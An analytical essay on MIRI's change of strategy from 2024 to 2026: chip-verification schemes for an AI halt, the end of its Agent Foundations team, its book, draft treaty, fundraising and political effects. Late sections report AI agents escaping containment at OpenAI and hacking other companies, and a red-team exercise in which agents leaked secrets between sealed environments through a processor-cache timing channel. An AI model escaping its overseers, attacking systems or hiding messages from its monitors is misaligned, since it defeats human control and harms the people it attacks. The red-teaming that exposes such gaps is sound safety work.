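In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) announced a research team of two, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and a plan to expand it to between five and eight people by the end of the year. The team would work on the technical side of regulation, favouring proposals that could still work as AI approached and passed human ability. It also planned to look for weaknesses in the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. According to MIRI's web page *Technical Governance Team*, one of the team's goals is to make sure the world could shut down dangerous AI development if countries broadly agreed to do so.

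Much of the team's early work was answering government consultations. By mid-May, MIRI had sent comments to an American agency about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run; to the White House budget office about how the government buys AI; and to the United Nations about an interim report on governing AI. The team later wrote to four US senators, including Mitt Romney, about their proposed framework for reducing AI risks. It advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology to add the risks of misaligned systems to its guidance on generative AI. It also told the US AI Safety Institute that its guidance on misuse should use less optimistic language and put more emphasis on the uncertainty in tests of a model's abilities.

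These requests were far more modest than a worldwide shutdown, so MIRI could use them to raise its concerns with officials who would not have discussed a halt. They also fit Thiergart's argument in January that regulators were short of technical advice, and they required little from MIRI. A member of the UN's advisory body wrote in a comment on Duleba's post that the body's interim report already called for "off-switches", although the rest of the report assumed that AI would not be a big deal any time soon.

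### Verifying an agreement

A paper from November shows how this research could support a halt. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how countries such as the United States and China could check that each was keeping an agreement on AI. They assumed that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. Good checks should therefore make cheating much harder, for example by slowing a forbidden training run by a factor of more than a hundred.

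Inspectors would start by finding the chips. Fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a datacentre. Older chips are harder to find, because millions already exist and nobody has kept a central register. Countries would have to declare them, let foreign inspectors count them, and accept security cameras in their datacentres. None of this needs new technology, so countries could start almost immediately, but it would take a great deal of political will.

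Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make a different chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought chips secure enough to resist this were probably at least two years away.

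Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that nobody is using them to train a large model. A datacentre would keep a record of its chips' work, and inspectors would test the record, for instance by repeating part of the work on computers that both sides trust. The datacentre would then have to show that the unverified chip time was too little for a forbidden training run.

In an invented example, a datacentre running 10,000 chips for thirty days provides 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs a million chip-hours, this datacentre cannot have carried one out alone, but three like it could have done so together, with 1.08 million unexplained chip-hours between them. Scher and Thiergart worried a good deal that a government could cheat this way, by splitting a run among many sites, which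 engineers call distributed training. Inspectors might therefore have to watch even fairly small sites.

One remedy they found promising was to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data about the corrections gradient descent makes to the network, while chips that only answer users' questions send out very little data, because their output is text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but limit the group's outside connection to a speed that is enough for text and much too slow for training. Engineers could probably build this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see anyone's code. MIRI was still publishing work on the idea in July 2026.

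Most of the methods in the paper needed years of development, although Scher and Thiergart thought a government that made them a priority could have basic versions within months. They also assumed worldwide political will on the scale of America's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and political will was what MIRI found hardest to get. Scher and Thiergart mentioned a global pause only as a more ambitious goal for which many of the same tools would be useful. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) later presented the research more directly as preparation for a halt.

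The paper would be most useful if MIRI's campaign succeeded, because governments would then need to know how to enforce their agreement. It may also help the campaign, since governments are more willing to sign an agreement when they can detect cheating. Scher and Thiergart noted that good verification methods had helped bring about earlier international agreements.

Counting chips does not stop developers from finding better algorithms. A reader of the May strategy thought that algorithms were improving at least as fast as training runs were growing, and that researchers found most of the improvements through small experiments, which a limit on large runs would not affect. On those assumptions, the limit would less than double the time until AGI, so if AGI was six years away, it would arrive in less than twelve.

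Duleba replied that this made it even more important for powerful people to understand the danger itself, because they could then adapt the rules as circumstances changed. She also hoped that even a little extra time might be enough for some of the human enhancement that Soares had proposed. Yudkowsky's proposal in *TIME* had partly addressed the problem by lowering the limit as algorithms improved, but governments cannot keep lowering it without eventually restricting ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a later paper, starts from the view that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as chips, and examines how governments could check limits on research. Such an agreement would be much more intrusive than one covering only chips.

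### The end of the Agent Foundations team

In its June newsletter, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. As AI advanced quickly, they had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time.

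MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor. As sponsor, MIRI would have received and managed donations reserved for the team. They decided that parting ways "made the most sense", but the newsletter did not explain why they had rejected the alternatives. It praised the team's "stellar work".

In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the Agent Foundations team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding, so he asked readers for monthly donations. In the first half of the year, he had spent much of his research time on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on applying for grants and jobs. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same research, and he intended to. His main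 question was when an AI that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that make it safe.

Demski was also tired of working in secret. There had always been an idea at MIRI that if researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he never knew what. He thought the lack of outside feedback significantly slowed research. MIRI had adopted its privacy policy in 2018 largely because it believed the opposite, based on its researchers' impressions. Demski's view is also an impression, but he formed it after years of working under the policy.

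Someone helping the team with its plans expected to find a fiscal sponsor for most of its members. The members had not yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, so the most likely arrangement was an umbrella organisation that would host them as individuals. Another reader thought this was healthier than pushing them to agree.

In December a member of MIRI's communications team told Roko, who had asked what MIRI was doing, that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

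MIRI could have afforded to keep the team for a while longer, though it had reasons to be careful. Late in 2024, it expected to spend $5.6 million that year and finish with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It cancelled a planned fundraiser because it did not urgently need the money. It expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025. At the middle of that range, an extra $1 million a year for a small research team would have used up its reserves about four months sooner. Earlier in 2024, however, MIRI had expected its reserves to fall below two years' spending, and it did not know whether the people who had funded alignment research would fund advocacy.

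### The purpose of a halt

When the news reached LessWrong, a reader asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor research that it thought somebody had to do. The reader argued that a pause is valuable because people can use the extra time, and that even if MIRI wanted to leave alignment to people with enhanced intelligence, those people would benefit from as much earlier work as possible. The reader also wondered whether an organisation that wanted a worldwide ban on research into machine intelligence should still call itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

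Bensinger answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, though he personally was glad the work existed. He added that MIRI was open to both alignment and other projects, whether they were promising with a pause or without one. Another reader asked what alignment projects he had in mind, and nobody from MIRI replied.

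His answer does not fully meet the objection. MIRI's published reason for ending the research was that it would not produce results in time. That is a good reason if there is no halt, but a halt would extend the deadline, and the value of continuing would depend on how long the halt lasted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory needs fifteen more years of work by a team of this size and that a halt begins in 2030. A new team starting then would finish in 2045, which is soon enough if the halt lasts thirty years but too late if it lasts ten. A team that had kept working since 2024 would finish in 2039, before even the ten-year halt ended.

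MIRI was asking for an indefinite halt, so it could reasonably think that a few years of early work would matter little. But the example assumes that somebody can rebuild the team, which may be hard if its members have taken jobs elsewhere. One critic argued that the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which people gain useful insights about alignment. By that measure, advocacy can still be the better investment if MIRI can lengthen the delay many times over but raise the rate only slightly. That would not by itself be a reason to let the rate fall when maintaining it takes few resources.

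The person helping the team had first thought the decision a serious mistake, and had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that AI systems might for a period be able to do much of alignment research, and that this kind of theory should be ready for them to build on. The strength of this argument depends on who was right in the 2022 dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky over how much alignment research an AI could do before it became dangerous. If Christiano was right that it could do a good deal, a well-developed theory could be extremely valuable, because researchers would know what to ask for and how to recognise a good answer, but the case for having it ready is much weaker if Yudkowsky was right.

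The critic never published the letter. After talking to the team, the critic decided that the researchers would be better off outside an organisation with so little hope for their work, because they could raise their own money and set their own agenda. Another reader thought both sides would benefit, because MIRI could take more political risks and the researchers could approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics. These are good reasons for separating the team from MIRI, but they do not explain why MIRI left the researchers to look for money on their own, because a grant for a year or two would have made them just as independent.

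Ending the team therefore follows from MIRI's stated beliefs only with an added premise. One possible premise is that a halt would last so long, or that enhanced people would do the work so much better, that theory from the 2020s would add little. Soares and Yudkowsky had come close to saying this. Another is that the researchers would soon find support elsewhere and continue the work without MIRI, but Demski's experience that summer shows how uncertain this was. MIRI's refusal to act as fiscal sponsor is harder to explain, because donors would have paid for the research. Its managers may have had no attention to spare, or may have thought the connection would harm MIRI or the researchers, but MIRI gave neither reason.

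## 2025–2026: what the advocacy has produced

In 2024 MIRI was considering a short book for general readers. Yudkowsky and Soares published it on 16 September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it is still the most visible result of the new strategy. Since then, public attention to the danger has surged and the heads of leading AI companies have called for a slowdown, but no government has agreed to a halt. MIRI deserves only part of the credit for the change in mood.

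### The book

The book's main claim is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people at everything) with methods and knowledge anything like today's. MIRI repeated this claim in its fundraising appeal that winter. Yudkowsky and Soares did not think the situation was hopeless, because nobody had built a superintelligence yet and people could still prevent it.

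The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church praised it, and other endorsers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. A retired three-star general and several former directors at the White House National Security Council also endorsed it, so MIRI had reached some of the national security experts it had set out to persuade.

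Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stephen Marche of *The New York Times* compared it to a Scientology manual and likened reading it to being stuck in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. David Shariatmadari of *The Guardian* found it clear, if hard to swallow, and thought anyone who cares about the future had a responsibility to read it. Neither comment helps much in deciding whether the book's claim is true, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treated as the only question that matters.

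Kraus (2025) took up that question for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. If he is right, the book's certainty is unjustified, but governments might still have good reason to act, since they take precautions against disasters far less likely than the one Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

Some of the disappointment came from readers who were already worried about AI. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the book for not explaining in detail how modern AI systems work, why advanced versions could be dangerous and why current safety work would probably fail. The reviewer had been excited about the book and knew that many leading researchers feared extinction. Another critic complained that one chapter contained effectively no empirical research. A defender replied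 that nobody can observe a future disaster, so people have to judge the argument by its logic. That is partly right, but the argument also includes claims about what training does to neural networks, and researchers can test some of those now.

*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician's post from 2026, suggests how the book persuades people. A year earlier, colleagues had stared in disbelief when the mathematician explained it. Now they stared and asked, "So what should I do now?" By talking to people and pointing them to the book, the mathematician had persuaded about twenty of them to put the chance of doom above 5%. The mathematician thought this worked largely because they already trusted each other. A commenter found that recommending a book rarely worked without a long introduction or unusual influence over the reader. Meanwhile, some top mathematicians were leaving for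 OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about extinction.

### The draft agreement

MIRI's governance team published its research agenda in May 2025. In it Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways in which governments might handle advanced AI:

- **Light touch.** Governments regulate about as little as they do now.
- **National project.** The United States races to build advanced AI first and takes control of its development worldwide.
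- **Threat of sabotage.** Countries slow one another's projects by sabotage and deterrence.
- **Off switch and halt.** Countries build the capacity to stop dangerous AI work, and then agree to stop it.

Barnett and Scher thought that every option except a halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. This follows if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, because the other three all leave somebody free to build a superintelligence sooner or later. But a country choosing among the four also has to consider how likely each is to succeed, and a failed attempt at a halt might lead to one of the others.

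MIRI put a tentative treaty on the book's website when the book came out, and in November 2025 its governance team published a longer version as a draft international agreement. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited the development of superintelligence. Members would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model, and forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, discussed the main methods of enforcement: limits on training, tracking of chips, and inspections.

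The limit on training and the tracking of chips depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agreement forbids any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and that one advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days, while ten chips would need almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore ignore someone with ten chips, but they would have to know about every cluster of 1,000. The draft restricts research as well as chips because a better algorithm might let developers train an equally capable model with a hundredth of the computing, which ten chips could do in a month.

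One participant in the mathematicians' discussion thought self-improving AI was inevitable whatever treaties countries signed, because the commercial and military reasons to build it were too strong. The participant expected at least the US National Security Agency to go ahead. Chip tracking would partly address this, since a secret project on that scale needs a great many chips. But the governments running the inspections would also have the most to gain from cheating, so each would have to let its rivals inspect its most sensitive sites. Bourgon was due to debate another critic, Dean Ball, at Yale on whether governments should ban superintelligence, but a travel delay kept Ball away and Bourgon gave an interview instead.

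The research has won some respect outside MIRI. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covered an earlier paper on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress, and thought it helpful to set out what that would take. MIRI said that people in governments and think tanks had called some of the team's work the best of its kind. But the team was only beginning to turn general plans into specific laws that a politician could propose, and no country has adopted the draft agreement.

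### The response of donors

In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to spend around $8 million in 2026. It wanted two years of reserves, or $16 million, but had $10 million, so it set a target of $6 million. The book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, 57% of the target. Individual donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had promised to match donations up to $1.6 million, gave that full amount. MIRI still called this the strongest fundraiser in its history. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to meet the target, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Altogether, the gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

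Many of MIRI's earlier supporters were willing to pay for advocacy. Of about 350 donors in December, 155 had given before, and they provided 62% of the individual donations. Moskovitz had also funded earlier research, since his fortune was the main source of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. His latest gift was more than five times the total of December's individual donations, so MIRI's finances still depend on a few rich people, as they did when it was doing secret research.

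The money shows that MIRI can continue, but it is little evidence of whether the advocacy works. In *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked which past projects had been clear successes, how MIRI could tell, and what they showed about its ability to run new ones. MIRI could not have fully answered for its communications, because its appeal said it still needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and formats were effective. Donors to the 2017 research had also lacked a way to judge it. Unlike that research, the advocacy was public, but nobody had measured its effects well.

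### Public opinion and politics

MIRI believes the public now takes the danger more seriously. In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI wrote that its staff found friends and strangers much more aware of it, and that mainstream reports on the AI industry routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence. These impressions come from people who wanted the campaign to work. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) gives a little more evidence. A survey before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard suggested the talk had affected the audience's views. At the end of a public debate in which Soares took part, the host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, declared his support for a treaty banning superintelligence. *The AI Doc*, a documentary with interviews of two MIRI staff, sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, though MIRI admitted that it had not reached a critical mass. None of this shows how many people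 would accept the consequences of a halt, such as restrictions on computing or a confrontation with a country that refused to sign.

The events of the summer probably did more than any campaign to bring the risk of human extinction into the news. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) recalled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Within days public attention to the risk surged, and the heads of leading AI companies called for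 a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*.

Politicians have responded too. Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum in April on AI as an existential threat and said there that Congress had held "no serious discussion" of it. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which has not become law. Such a ban has to define which capabilities make a system superintelligent, and people will disagree about that. A limit on computing is easier to apply but is less closely tied to whether a particular system is dangerous.

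Governments have talked about AI more than they have reached agreements on it. AI was a major topic at the United Nations General Assembly in September and at Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, where the United States and China began a dialogue on the subject (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a global framework for managing the risks of AI. Such a framework could lead to a halt, but it could also set rules under which companies go on building more powerful systems.

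The year tested Soares's 2022 prediction that warning shots would probably not change much. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalled that twenty years earlier sceptical computer scientists had said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. Both had now happened, and he had no patience with colleagues who kept finding new reasons to wait. The public and some politicians reacted more strongly than Soares had led readers to expect. But he has so far been right to doubt that governments would take measures strong enough to prevent a catastrophe, which was the question he cared about most.

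### MIRI's share of the change

Some of these developments clearly involve MIRI. Its staff wrote the book and the draft agreement, and several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. Bourgon, who had said in 2023 that talking to policymakers was well outside MIRI's expertise, gave evidence to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Scher spoke on verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board.

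MIRI may also have contributed to the Sanders bill. Yudkowsky and Soares briefed Sanders, according to *MIRI newsletter 125*, a summary of MIRI's news from March 2026. The forum followed in April and the bill in September. This timing is consistent with MIRI having influenced Sanders, but at the forum he cited warnings from many experts, and he might have done much the same without the briefing. MIRI's link to Guterres is weaker still, since his scientific board hears from many people and he made his appeal a year after Scher spoke to the board.

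MIRI does not claim to have caused the surge of attention in September. It wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun after Coxon's resignation, calls from company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. Yudkowsky's earlier writing had influenced many people in the field, and may have influenced some of those who spoke out. But he wrote much of it while MIRI was still mainly a research group, so that influence is not evidence that MIRI's 2023 change of strategy worked.

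Anthropic has moved closer to MIRI's position in one respect. In June it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI work so that society and alignment research could catch up. This is similar to the off switch that MIRI had wanted governments to build, although MIRI wants an indefinite stop, not just the option of a temporary pause. MIRI told readers that it was an excellent time to ask their political representatives to support a halt.

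MIRI's warning is much less unusual than it was in 2023, because a senator, company employees and many others now also warn of extinction. MIRI's detailed work on how to enforce a halt is probably harder to replace than another public warning. MIRI partly recognised this in its plan for 2026, which was to produce less new material and help others use what it already had. It also started AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and other subjects besides extinction, hoping to reach people who were not yet worried.

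In November 2026 it also launched a general advertising campaign, with a video meant for cinemas. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that the video did not define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten anyone. rcc argued that viewers already think extinction is bad and need a reason to connect it with AI. Another reader thought the video was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea. If so, the campaign may stir up people who are already worried, but it will persuade few others.

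Public alarm could also do harm. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that AI poses many real risks but thought the constant focus on extinction had made the situation worse. MIRI has more reason to measure this possibility than any other, because a campaign could leave the world less able to act if it made politicians neglect practical regulation or lost credibility when predictions failed.

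### Evidence on alignment

MIRI also changed course because it doubted that alignment research would succeed in time. The events of 2026 give its critics a better case than they had in 2023. AI systems can now do much more, and the great majority of their work is still useful to the people who ask for it. Their failures have been serious but not fatal, and researchers have been able to study them. This is closer to the gradual trouble Christiano expected in 2022 than to the sudden disaster Yudkowsky predicted. Morgan S (2026) observed in *Prosaic AI alignment* that Christiano's approach of aligning systems much like existing ones had more or less become the field's standard way of thinking.

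Developers can also look for weaknesses before a dangerous system exploits them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, described how OpenAI asked its own agents to attack the controls meant to contain them. Agents sealed in separate environments had to exchange secrets without a network connection or a shared file. They used the processor's cache, a small memory that holds recently used data and is faster to read than main memory. One agent removed chosen pieces of data from the cache, and another worked out the message from how long each piece took to reload. The agents were following instructions, so the exercise is evidence of their abilities, not their goals. It supports Christiano's view that researchers can learn a good deal from experiments, but it also shows how easily developers can overlook a gap in those controls.

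Other evidence is less encouraging. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported concerns that GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead admitted the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent systems.

Developers have made today's systems useful without knowing how to align much more capable ones, and people who work on AI safety still disagree about how well alignment is going. The evidence supports MIRI's demand for an off switch more strongly than its near certainty of disaster. A government that thinks alignment has an even chance of succeeding would still want to be able to stop AI development if alignment started to fail.

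### AI and the pace of theory

MIRI ended its Agent Foundations team in 2024 because it thought mathematical theory would take too long. Since then, AI has become very good at mathematics. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration that AI can solve major open problems in many areas (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Aaronson noted the same month that AI had begun to solve even the Clay Millennium Problems, seven questions each with a $1 million prize.

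Researchers are already using some of this ability for alignment. Clark also described how a researcher at Resolution, a safety start-up, used AI agents to translate a difficult theorem in geometry, the resolution of singularities, into a form that a computer can check. The researcher and the agents wrote a 112-page plan, and the agents carried it out in about a week, producing some 600,000 lines of code for about $135,000. Resolution needed the theorem for singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a neural network's errors affects what the network learns. It has since used the code to extend that theory. A small group could not have considered such a project a few years ago.

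How much this helps Agent Foundations depends on whether the slow part is proving theorems or finding the right concepts. Suppose, as before, that the theory needs fifteen years of work. If proofs take twelve of those years and AI makes them almost instant, about three years remain. If proofs take only three, about twelve remain, which is probably too long without a halt.

MIRI's own account of its research suggests that developing the concepts is the slow part. It called its goal deconfusion, and many of its problems have no agreed mathematical statement. One example, from a participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, is what an agent should expect if a mathematical truth were false. No such situation can exist, so somebody has to decide what a good answer would look like before anyone, human or machine, can prove things about it. Bessis (2026) described a similar experience in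 ordinary mathematics in *The fall of the theorem economy*, where he wrote that one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the preliminaries right.

The mathematician Daniel Litt made a similar distinction in Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (2026), an interview published on 1 September. He was impressed by an AI's unaided solution to the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. But he thought AI still struggled to build theories and identify the right questions. This limit may not last, as one mathematician has already used the AI models Claude and GPT to write more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, arranged in eight research agendas, though somebody still has to judge which problems matter.

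People who have worked on this kind of theory are not necessarily more hopeful. When a reader asked several of them, including Demski and Garrabrant, about the state of the field, TsviBT replied that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving the problem. TsviBT did not think it was feasible even to direct newcomers to the parts that matter, and suggested that mathematicians work on increasing human intelligence instead. Soares and Yudkowsky have said similar things since 2023. MIRI still supports a small amount of its own technical alignment research because, according to a former employee, nobody wants a halt to last forever.

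Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, and then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Timothy Gowers, whose quick comment on a draft had encouraged MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013, joined the new institute's scientific advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), Gowers wrote that Tsimerman readily admits that a treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term. Tsimerman works on theory anyway because he thinks everyone is needed to work on the problem. Reducing the chance of extinction by only 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.

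His reasoning supports MIRI's decision to prioritize a halt, but not its decision to stop sponsoring most theoretical work. The person who drafted an open letter in 2024 had argued that the theory should be ready for AI systems to build on, an argument that is now much stronger. But those systems may also bring AGI closer, so theorists will have more time only if AI speeds up their work more than it shortens the deadline, or if governments agree to a halt.
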